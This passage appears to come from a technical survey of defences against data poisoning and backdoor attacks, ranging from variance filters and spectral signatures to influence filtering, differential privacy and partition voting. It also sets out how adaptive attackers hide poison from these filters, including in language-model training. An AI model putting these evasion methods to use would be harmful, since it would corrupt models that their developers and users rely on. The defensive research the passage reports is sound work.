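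A covariance filter can also remove the 30,000 copies of one clean point from the earlier example, and the defender loses only the original clean point. The filter also detects the noisier version of the attack, which still adds a variance of about 141 along the shared axis.

The defender has to know roughly how much clean data vary, and random sampling makes this harder. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, the most variable direction has a sample variance of about 1.21 by chance alone, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. With only 10,000 points, the sample variance is about 4. A defender with little data must therefore set a higher limit, which lets the attacker add more variance without being detected.

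### From means to gradients

Limiting how far the class means can shift protects a classifier that uses only those means. For other models, *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the same filter to gradients. Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so poison changes the fitted weights by shifting this average. To shift it, the poisoned gradients must be large and point in a consistent direction, which gives them a high variance.

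Sever trains the model as usual and calculates each point's gradient at the fitted weights. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards the points with the highest scores along it, and retrains, repeating the process until the variance is acceptable. Sever looks for gradients that push the model in the same direction, unlike the EPIC defence, which looks for poisons whose gradients are isolated from all others.

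Sever's guarantee holds even if the attacker replaces clean points as well as adding new ones. Let q be the corrupted share of the whole dataset. The guarantee requires that, at every set of weights the model could have, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and their average lies within σ√q of the true average gradient. Then, with probability at least 90%, Sever returns weights at which the length of the true average gradient is at most a constant times σ√q, plus an allowance for inexact training. This limit doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, although more dimensions require more data to satisfy the assumptions.

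If the loss is convex, a small gradient means that the average loss is close to the lowest possible. In a deep network, it might mean only that training has stopped at a poor solution. For the hinge loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess loss that grows with the fourth root of q. At 3% poison, the fourth root is about 0.4, and the bound multiplies this by an unstated constant, so it guarantees little against the attacks on Enron.

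### Sever against the attacks on linear models

The experiments used a simpler version of Sever that discards a fixed share of the points in each round and stops after a set number of rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated attacks on Enron with the algorithm of Koh and colleagues, using 96 different settings. With 1% poison, the worst attack raised Sever's test error to 7.3%, compared with 3% on clean data. The other defences, which included sphere and loss sanitizers, had worst-case errors between 13.4% and 20.5%.

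With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. Some of the poisoned points initially had zero hinge loss and therefore no gradient, so Sever could not detect them. The refitted model misclassified these points once Sever had removed other poison, but the procedure stopped after two rounds. With a third round, the error on the six worst attacks never exceeded 7.4%.

Sever did much better than the earlier sanitizers, but the test favoured it in two ways. The number of points it discarded depended on the true poison fraction, which a defender wouldn't know. The attacks also came from a method designed to evade other filters, and the researchers merely picked the ones that happened to work best against Sever.

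The researchers also tested an attacker who took Sever into account, using a regression task that predicted the biological activity of candidate drugs. They designed poison with two adjustable settings to make the model predict zero for every input. With 10% poison tuned against the other defences, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences and 1.23 without poison. When the researchers tuned the settings against Sever instead, its error remained fairly low. An attacker free to choose every poisoned point might do more damage.

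Larger amounts of poison are harder to control, as shown by Sever's poor results against the stealthy regression attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. When poison makes up 45% of the training set, the highest share in their tests, an added variance of 1 lets the mean shift by 0.9 instead of 0.17.

### One chosen input

Limiting how far the mean can shift controls the average error, but a targeted attack needs to change only one prediction. In the Gaussian example, a test point from the positive class, like any other point, lies about 100 from its class centre, in a direction almost at right angles to the line between the centres. The attacker poisons the data along that direction, moving the positive mean away from the test point and the negative mean towards it.

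Suppose the attacker adds a variance of only 0.1. Each mean moves by √(0.03 × 0.1), or 0.055. The classifier scores a point by its inner product with the difference between the means. Before poisoning, a typical point of the positive class scores 4 × 2 = 8. The shift changes this point's score by −2 × 0.055 × 100 = −11, so the score becomes negative and the classifier mislabels the point. The overall error rate is still 2.3%.

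The attacker needs to shift each poisoned point by only 1.9 along the chosen axis, and the point can otherwise vary like a clean one. The variance along that axis is then 1.1, which is less than the 1.21 that arises by chance in the most variable direction, so the covariance filter would discard nothing. Even the revised premise fails for this attack, because the group need not be unusual in any way the filter can measure.

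### Spectral signatures

A backdoor attack also leaves the average error almost unchanged. The attacker teaches the model to give a chosen label to any input that carries a particular mark, called a trigger, while ordinary inputs get their usual labels. But the poisoned examples share the trigger, so a network that learns to rely on it may give them similar features.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find the poison. The defender trains a network on all the data and records each image's features from one of the later layers. For each class, the defender finds the direction in which the features vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class mean along that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring images from each class and retrains from scratch. The number removed per class is 1.5 times an upper estimate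 of the number of poisons. With 250 poisons on CIFAR-10, that is 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 7.5% of the training set.

The theory requires the clean and poisoned features to be far apart. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the filter works when the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/q, where q is the poisoned share of the class. When q is 5%, this minimum distance is about 11σ. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so closer groups may also be separable.

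On CIFAR-10, the attack added images from one class, marked with a trigger such as a coloured pixel and labelled as another class. In most tests, 250 of these images were enough to make the network misclassify the large majority of test images with the trigger. The filter usually removed all but a few of the poisons. In the worst case it left 57, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

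The same filter failed on raw pixels, where a small trigger has little effect on the variance. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label well. Premise (3), that the score stays reliable on poisoned data, therefore holds better here than for feature collisions, where training hid the poison.

Tran and colleagues also tried filters designed for robust training, the family that includes Sever, and found that these filters could not reliably detect backdoor poison. This may be because a trained network fits the poison well, so the poisoned points have small gradients.

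### When clean data vary more than the poison

These filters score points along the direction with the most variance, but clean data may vary most in some harmless direction. Suppose that one feature in the Gaussian example, such as image brightness, has a variance of 400, more than the 284 along the poisoned axis. The filter would score points by brightness, discard very bright and very dark clean points, and keep the poison.

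Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets, and their filter still removed every poisoned car image from it. But Diakonikolas and colleagues list the problem as a limitation of Sever, because real data often have large variance in a few directions and little in many others.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that a trigger's effect is often hidden in directions where clean features vary little. The trigger was a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images. The attack worked with more than about 64 poisons, but the spectral filter became reliable only at around 512. With 64 to 256 poisons, the filter removed mostly clean images, and the attack then succeeded more often than it did with no defence.

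The formula for added variance suggests why backdoor poison is harder to find when there is less of it. If the network displaces each triggered image by about the same distance however many there are, the variance they add shrinks in proportion to their number, even while the attack still works. This differs from an attack that has to move a mean, where using fewer points means placing them further away, which makes them more visible.

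SPECTRE rescales the features so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. In the brightness example, whitening reduces the variance along the brightness direction from 400 to 1 but leaves the variance along the poisoned axis at 284, so the filter can find it. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which tries to recover the clean mean and covariance despite the poison.

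That estimator is accurate if the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution and the defender has enough examples, a number that grows with d²/ε². Hayase and colleagues had features with 4,096 dimensions and only 5,000 images per class, so they first projected the features onto fewer dimensions. Too few dimensions may leave out the direction that exposes the poison, while too many make the covariance estimate unreliable. In one test, the defence failed completely with 60 dimensions. They chose the number with a separate algorithm, but the theorem for Gaussian data doesn't guarantee that it works on real features.

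After whitening, SPECTRE combines all the directions into one score. A direction with the normal variance of 1 gets a weight of 1, and the most variable direction gets a weight of e⁴, about 55. This is a compromise between measuring a point's total distance from the mean and measuring its distance along one direction only. The compromise matters if the attacker uses several triggers. In one such attack, the attacker gives each group of poisons a different pixel and then shows all the pixels together at test time. The table shows how many poisons remained after filtering with each score:

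| Pixels used as triggers | Poisons added | Left by total distance | Left by SPECTRE's score | Left by top direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 2 | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 3 | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Other researchers have found cases where these filters fail. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poison had neither a visible trigger nor an obviously wrong label. The spectral filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisons, but in most tests none of the flagged images were poisons. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so the poisons must have been less extreme than typical clean images along the direction the filter used.

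*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets that had been compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE could separate the poison in a dataset of house numbers but not in CIFAR-10. On STL10, another photo dataset, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

### Removing the separation

An attacker who knows about these filters can try to make clean and poisoned features look alike. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of training as well as the data. The attacker trains the classifier together with a second network, which tries to tell from the features whether an image carries the trigger. The classifier's training objective is

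classification loss − λ × (loss of the second network)

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. Reducing this objective keeps the classifier accurate, on the attacker's chosen labels as well as the ordinary ones, while making the second network's task as hard as possible.

On CIFAR-10, the spectral filter reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. Activation clustering, a defence that splits each class's features into two clusters and tests whether one is poison, reduced the ordinary attack's success rate to 1.9%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time.

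These results matter to a defender who receives a model from someone else and uses its features to filter the data. Defenders who train the model themselves would not include the attacker's extra term, so Tan and Shokri's attack doesn't show that poisoned data alone can remove the separation.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) addressed that gap in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They suggest that poisoned and clean features separate because the network learns to use the trigger as a shortcut and ignores the rest of the image. Their attacker discourages this by leaving the correct labels on some images that contain the trigger. The network then has to combine the trigger with the content of the image, which brings the poisoned features closer to the clean ones.

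Correctly labelled images with the trigger also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues compensate by using fainter or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. Varying the partial triggers also keeps the poisons from forming a tight cluster. Qi and colleagues report that these attacks evade existing defences based on separation, with a high success rate and little loss of ordinary accuracy. A backdoor attack can therefore work without separation in feature space, although such separation is common.

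### Properties the attacker needs

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting backdoor examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. An assumption can be judged by how much an attacker loses by violating it. For a class mean, the variance bound gives this loss exactly. *TraceGuard* looks for properties that play a similar role in image-text datasets.

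It argues that a few poisons can change a model trained on a much larger dataset only if they reinforce one another, so they must share some pattern, such as a phrase or a repeated link between one subject and another. The researchers support this with an approximate analysis of influence but acknowledge that the analysis doesn't guarantee the pattern will appear in the features they measure.

TraceGuard computes those features with public image and text encoders, so the suspect data cannot change the encoders. Suppose an attacker adds the same phrase about bananas to the captions of many photographs of boats. TraceGuard calculates six features, which would detect this in different ways:

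- Two features measure whether an example's neighbours in one medium also resemble it in the other. The most similar photographs show boats, but their captions say nothing about bananas. One feature starts from the nearest images and the other from the nearest texts.
- One compares the examples reached by moving to similar images and then to similar texts with those reached in the opposite order.
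- One measures how much less similar the neighbours are in the other medium than in the medium used to find them.
- One records how often an example's most common phrase appears in the whole dataset.
- One measures how much better the caption fits the nearby images after the removal of a phrase.

An ordinary photograph with an odd caption might look suspicious on one of these features. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It then chooses how much to remove by looking for a group whose average count is much higher than everyone else's. For a group that makes up a share s of the dataset, it maximises

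s × (difference in average count − 2)

For example, a group of 2% with a difference of 3.6 scores 0.032, while a group of 10% with a difference of 2.2 scores 0.020, so TraceGuard would choose the 2% group. It may then replace that group with all examples that share an uncommon phrase, or with a smaller group set apart by a sharp drop in one of the features. The defender doesn't have to estimate the poison fraction.

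Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. Thirteen of the attacks had a success rate of 1% or less against models trained on the filtered data, although one of the 13 had hardly worked even without a defence. Which examples were removed mattered more than how many. Against one attack, removing the same number of examples at random left a success rate above 87%, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard.

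A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. Removing all the poison reduced that rate to 1.55%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed was enough for the attack to work.

### TraceGuard against an informed attacker

The researchers also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked and varied the images, the wording or both. In one test, varying both reduced the share of poison detected to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate with no defence in place from 87.4% to 8.1%. As the researchers had hoped, the attacker could hide the shared pattern only by making the attack much weaker.

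TraceGuard did worse against another attack, which relied on a trigger in the text. Using just two alternative phrasings cut detection to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.5%. The properties TraceGuard relies on are therefore harder to suppress in some attacks than in others, and when an attacker does suppress them, nothing comparable to the variance bound limits the damage.

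TraceGuard also needs a fairly large group of poisons. It missed the poison at all four non-zero rates tested below 5%. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean multi-source dataset, because harmless data also contain repeated phrases and unusual pairings.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on malware detectors still succeeded 82% of the time on average under the strongest of six defences. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned text for language models survived eleven data-level defences, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE. However, their datasets usually contained only poison, so a filter had no clean majority to compare it with.

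## Measuring or limiting influence instead of typicality

The group filters in the last section still rely on a version of premise (2), because they work only if the harmful data are unusual by some measure. Other defences drop this premise. A defender can estimate how much each example changes the model and discard the most influential ones, however ordinary they look. Or they can leave the poison in the data and limit its effect, either by clipping gradients and adding noise during training or by training many separate models and taking a vote.

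### Filtering by estimated influence

An influence filter estimates how much each training example changes the model's loss on a trusted validation set. To a first approximation, the poison's total effect on that loss is the sum of its points' individual effects, so a small amount of poison can do much harm only if its points have high influence on average. This is true wherever the points lie in feature space, so giving them typical features does not in itself help the attacker. An attacker who can add more points needs less influence from each one, which makes each harder to tell from a clean example.

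The poison in a targeted attack can also have little influence on the validation loss unless the validation set happens to contain examples similar to the target.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies an influence filter to language models that summarise documents. The attacker adds pairs of documents and summaries to the fine-tuning data. Each summary reverses its document's sentiment, contains toxic language, changes a fact or portrays a social group unfairly. The defender then takes four steps.

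1. Fine-tune the model on all the data.
2. Estimate each example's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean documents, and keep the 20% with the largest influence as suspects.
3. Check the suspects for signs of particular attacks, such as a negative summary of a positive document, and flag those that fail.
4. Adjust the model's weights to raise the loss on the flagged examples, which partly reverses what the model learned from them.

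The researchers tested nine models on six datasets. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the suspect examples included between 71% and 86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack. A random 20% of the data would have included about 20% of them.

They also tested an adaptive attack that spread the poison evenly across examples with high, medium and low influence. Recall, the share of poisoned examples the filter found, fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, fell from 89.2% to 84.6%.

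The recall figures are hard to reconcile with the method. The filter checks only the suspects, which never included more than 86% of the poison in the ordinary tests, yet recall was higher than 86%. In the adaptive attack, the suspects should have included only about a third of the poison. The recall figures may therefore count only the poison that reached the checks in step 3. If so, the filter found about a quarter of all the poison in the adaptive attack.

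Even so, the repaired models behaved nearly as well as before. Recovery, which Thota and Nilizadeh measure as the share of poisoned examples that no longer affect the model's behaviour, fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%, though elsewhere in the paper they give 78% to 82% for adaptive attacks. Poison with little influence may have done little harm, in which case the attacker gained little by hiding it.

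Their second defence checks the finished model instead of the data. The defender makes small changes to the opening sentences of test documents, such as misspellings or synonyms, and records how often the summaries leave those sentences out. The score is

(omission rate with changes − omission rate without) / (omission rate without)

Clean models scored 3.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the defender flags any model that scores above 7.5. Ordinary poisoned models averaged 8.5. Models poisoned by the adaptive attack averaged 8.1, and the check still flagged all of them. The check can therefore detect a poisoned model even when a data filter has missed most of the poison, but it can't identify the poisoned examples. The margin is narrow, and none of the attacks optimised the poison to lower this score. The check also depends on the tendency of summarisation models to rely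 heavily on the start of a document.

The repair reduced summary quality only slightly. ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with reference summaries, fell by about 0.004. Reversing the poison's effect took 14 minutes, compared with 18 for fine-tuning again without the poison, but average recovery was 85.3% instead of 100%. Reversal saves more time on big models, where fine-tuning again takes several hours and each reversal takes about 8 minutes, after an initial 3 hours to estimate influence.

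The method also needs clean validation documents. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without any could instead use the training examples with the least influence. An attacker who spreads poison across influence levels would place some of it among those examples.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differential privacy began as a way to keep a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data were in the training set. It requires some randomness in training and limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome. Let A(D) be the model that a random training procedure produces from the dataset D. The procedure is differentially private with parameter κ if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and every set of models S,

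P(A(D′) is in S) ≤ e^κ × P(A(D) is in S)

Most papers write ε where this formula has κ. A smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee. If S is the set of models that misclassify a certain image, the formula limits how much one poisoned example can raise the chance of that error.

To extend the guarantee to m poisoned examples, imagine adding them one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability by at most e^κ, so all m together can multiply it by at most e^(mκ). Suppose that training on clean data misclassifies the target 1% of the time. The guarantee then gives these limits on the chance of an error:

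| Poisoned examples | Limit when κ = 0.1 | Limit when κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 54.6% |
| 10 | 2.7% | none |
| 20 | 7.4% | none |
| 40 | 54.6% | none |
| 47 | none | none |

An attack that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 uses 500 images. To keep the chance of an error below 15% against such an attack, κ would have to be about 0.005. The usual training methods also satisfy only a weaker definition of differential privacy, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. This added term also grows with the number of poisons. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) accordingly describes differential privacy as giving statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

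The guarantee covers every possible example, so an inlier poison has no advantage over an outlier within it. To provide the guarantee, the defender computes a separate gradient for each example in each training step and clips any gradient longer than a chosen length C to exactly C. The defender then adds the gradients together, along with random noise in proportion to C. Clipping alone, however, removes an advantage that outliers had but leaves many inliers untouched. If C is 4, an outlier's gradient of length 50 is shortened by 92%, while a poison's gradient of length 4 is unchanged. Clipping also doesn't change a gradient's direction, so poisons whose gradients point the same way still add up, as Hoang's theorem on clipped gradients showed.

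Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, asked whether clipping and noise help in practice, even at settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They had found that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in different directions, and they called any defence that reduces these differences "gradient shaping".

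For indiscriminate attacks, they trained a linear classifier to tell pictures of dresses from pictures of coats, with poison fractions up to 40%. They measured the fall in accuracy as a share of the clean model's accuracy:

| Attack, 40% poison | Ordinary training | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 0.028 | 0.011 (C = 4) |
| Attack of Steinhardt and colleagues | 0.178 | 0.217 (C = 2) |

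Clipping more than halved the damage from random label flips but increased the damage from the stronger attack. Looser clipping, with C between 4 and 8, didn't reduce the stronger attack's damage either. This fits the argument about direction, since Steinhardt and colleagues' attack places most of its poison at very few points, which pull the model in the same direction. A small C also reduces the influence of clean examples that the model fits badly, and these may be the ones counteracting the poison. Adding noise to the clipped gradients worsened the results for label flips and didn't help against the stronger attack.

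Hong and colleagues call that attack unrealistic and are more optimistic about defending against targeted attacks. In their tests, clipping and noise stopped attacks that used a single poison and increased the number of poisons that multi-poison attacks needed to succeed.

Stopping gradient-matched poison takes much more noise. Geiping and colleagues tested differentially private training on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a pixel bound of 16. Getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points. They expected private training on ImageNet to be harder still. These results are from 2020, and newer methods of private training may lose less accuracy.

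### Training separate models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the poison's effect by letting each training example influence only one of k networks. The defender divides the training data into k parts and trains a separate network on each. Each network then votes on the class of a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

A fixed rule assigns each example to a part, using only the example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k, the number of parts. If an example's assignment depended on other data, such as its place in a list, one inserted point could shift many clean examples into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that a network changes only if its own data change. Under these conditions, adding or removing one example affects one part, one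 network and at most one vote.

The certificate follows by counting votes. Suppose the leading class has a votes and another class has b. The most damaging thing one poisoned example can do is move a vote from the leader to that rival, which reduces the gap by 2. After r poisoned examples, the gap is at least a − b − 2r. The prediction can't change while this is above zero against every rival. If the gap reaches exactly zero, the class with the lower number wins the tie. The vote therefore tolerates

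r = (a − b − z) / 2, rounded down

where z is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender calculates r for each rival and takes the smallest.

For example, 250 networks might give 150 votes to the leading class, 60 to the runner-up and 40 to the rest. The gap is 90, so 45 poisoned examples could tie the vote at 105 each. The prediction is therefore safe against 44 added examples if the runner-up wins ties, and 45 if the leader does. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the original from one part and may put the new version in another. Either way, the prediction is safe against only 22 altered examples.

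This argument holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, because it assumes that any single example can make a network vote however the attacker wants. An inlier poison therefore has no advantage over an outlier, and knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker get past the certificate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data.

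The defence is costly because each network sees only a small part of the data. With 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each has about 200 images to learn from. Levine and Feizi report these results, where the last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which the vote is still both correct and certified for half of the test images:

| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
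|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more networks allows larger gaps in the vote, since k networks can never tolerate more than k/2 changes, but it also makes each network less accurate and scatters the votes more. On MNIST, even a weak network is right often enough for the vote to work. On CIFAR-10, the best setting in the table tolerates 9 changes among 50,000 images and has an accuracy of 70.2%, while in other studies single networks trained on all the data reach about 95%.

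The gradient-matching attack alters 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 1,000 changes. Certifying a prediction against that many changes would take at least 2,000 networks trained on 25 images each, and nearly all of them would have to agree. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out an attack of this size, although the attack may still fail to change the vote's outcome.

Much of this loss of accuracy disappears if the attacker can change only labels. All the networks can then share features learned from all the images without their labels, and each needs only a few labels of its own. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's version for this case had an accuracy of 89.0% and tolerated 392 changed labels for half of the test images. Its certificate doesn't cover clean-label poison, which could corrupt the shared features.

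This trade-off may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, a theoretical paper from 2022, proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Partition voting reaches this limit if each network learns as efficiently as possible from its data. If the conjecture is right, no other defence can do much better without a learner that needs fewer examples.

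### Better use of the votes

Later methods strengthen the certificate by using more of the available information. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several networks, in a fixed pattern that limits how many votes one poison can affect. This requires training many more networks.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) keeps the networks and changes how the defender counts their votes. In a simple vote, networks that choose neither of the two leading classes don't affect the gap between them. In a run-off, every network votes again between those two classes, using the scores it has already computed. In the example with 250 networks, if 30 of the 40 remaining networks prefer the leader to the runner-up, the second round is 180 to 70. The gap rises from 90 to 110, so the second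 round can tolerate 54 poisoned examples instead of 44. If the 40 networks split evenly, the gap stays at 90.

The attacker also gets new options, such as pushing the leader out of the first round or helping a third class reach the second round. The certificate must cover whichever option needs the fewest poisons. Rezaei and colleagues still found a net gain. Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly and certified against a given number of changes, by up to 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. A version that uses extra computation to improve each network beat the previous best method by around 12 to 27 points in some settings. Accuracy on clean data may fall slightly. In some cases, a run-off with the original partitions beat Finite Aggregation with about 1/32 of the training computation.

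In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) still describe partition voting as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. They question the assumption that one poisoned example is always enough to change a network's vote. If the defender can calculate how many poisoned examples each network withstands, the certificate can include those numbers. In the same example, the attacker must move 45 votes from the leader to the runner-up. If changing each vote takes three poisoned examples, the attacker needs 135, and the prediction is safe against 134.

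For label flips on CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that 10 networks with this extra information could certify up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 networks without it. Using fewer networks leaves more data for each, so accuracy could fall less. However, the result covers changed labels in idealised, infinitely wide networks, not poisoned images.

Voting can also protect a model well beyond what its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 language models voting on each token (a word or piece of a word). An existing attack manipulated 10% of the preference data, the human judgements used to tune a model's answers, to change what the model wrote about a chosen subject. For the small model OLMo-1B, when the subject was Donald Trump, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single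 model and 1.49% of the time against the vote. The highest success rate against the vote, across four subjects and two settings for output randomness, was 5.73%.

The vote-counting argument can't explain this result. Twenty models can tolerate at most 10 changed examples, and if the manipulated data were spread evenly, every model would have trained on about the same share of poison as the single model did. Each of the 20 had fewer examples to learn the attacker's pattern from, which may have weakened the attack. An attacker who designed the poison for smaller training sets might do better.
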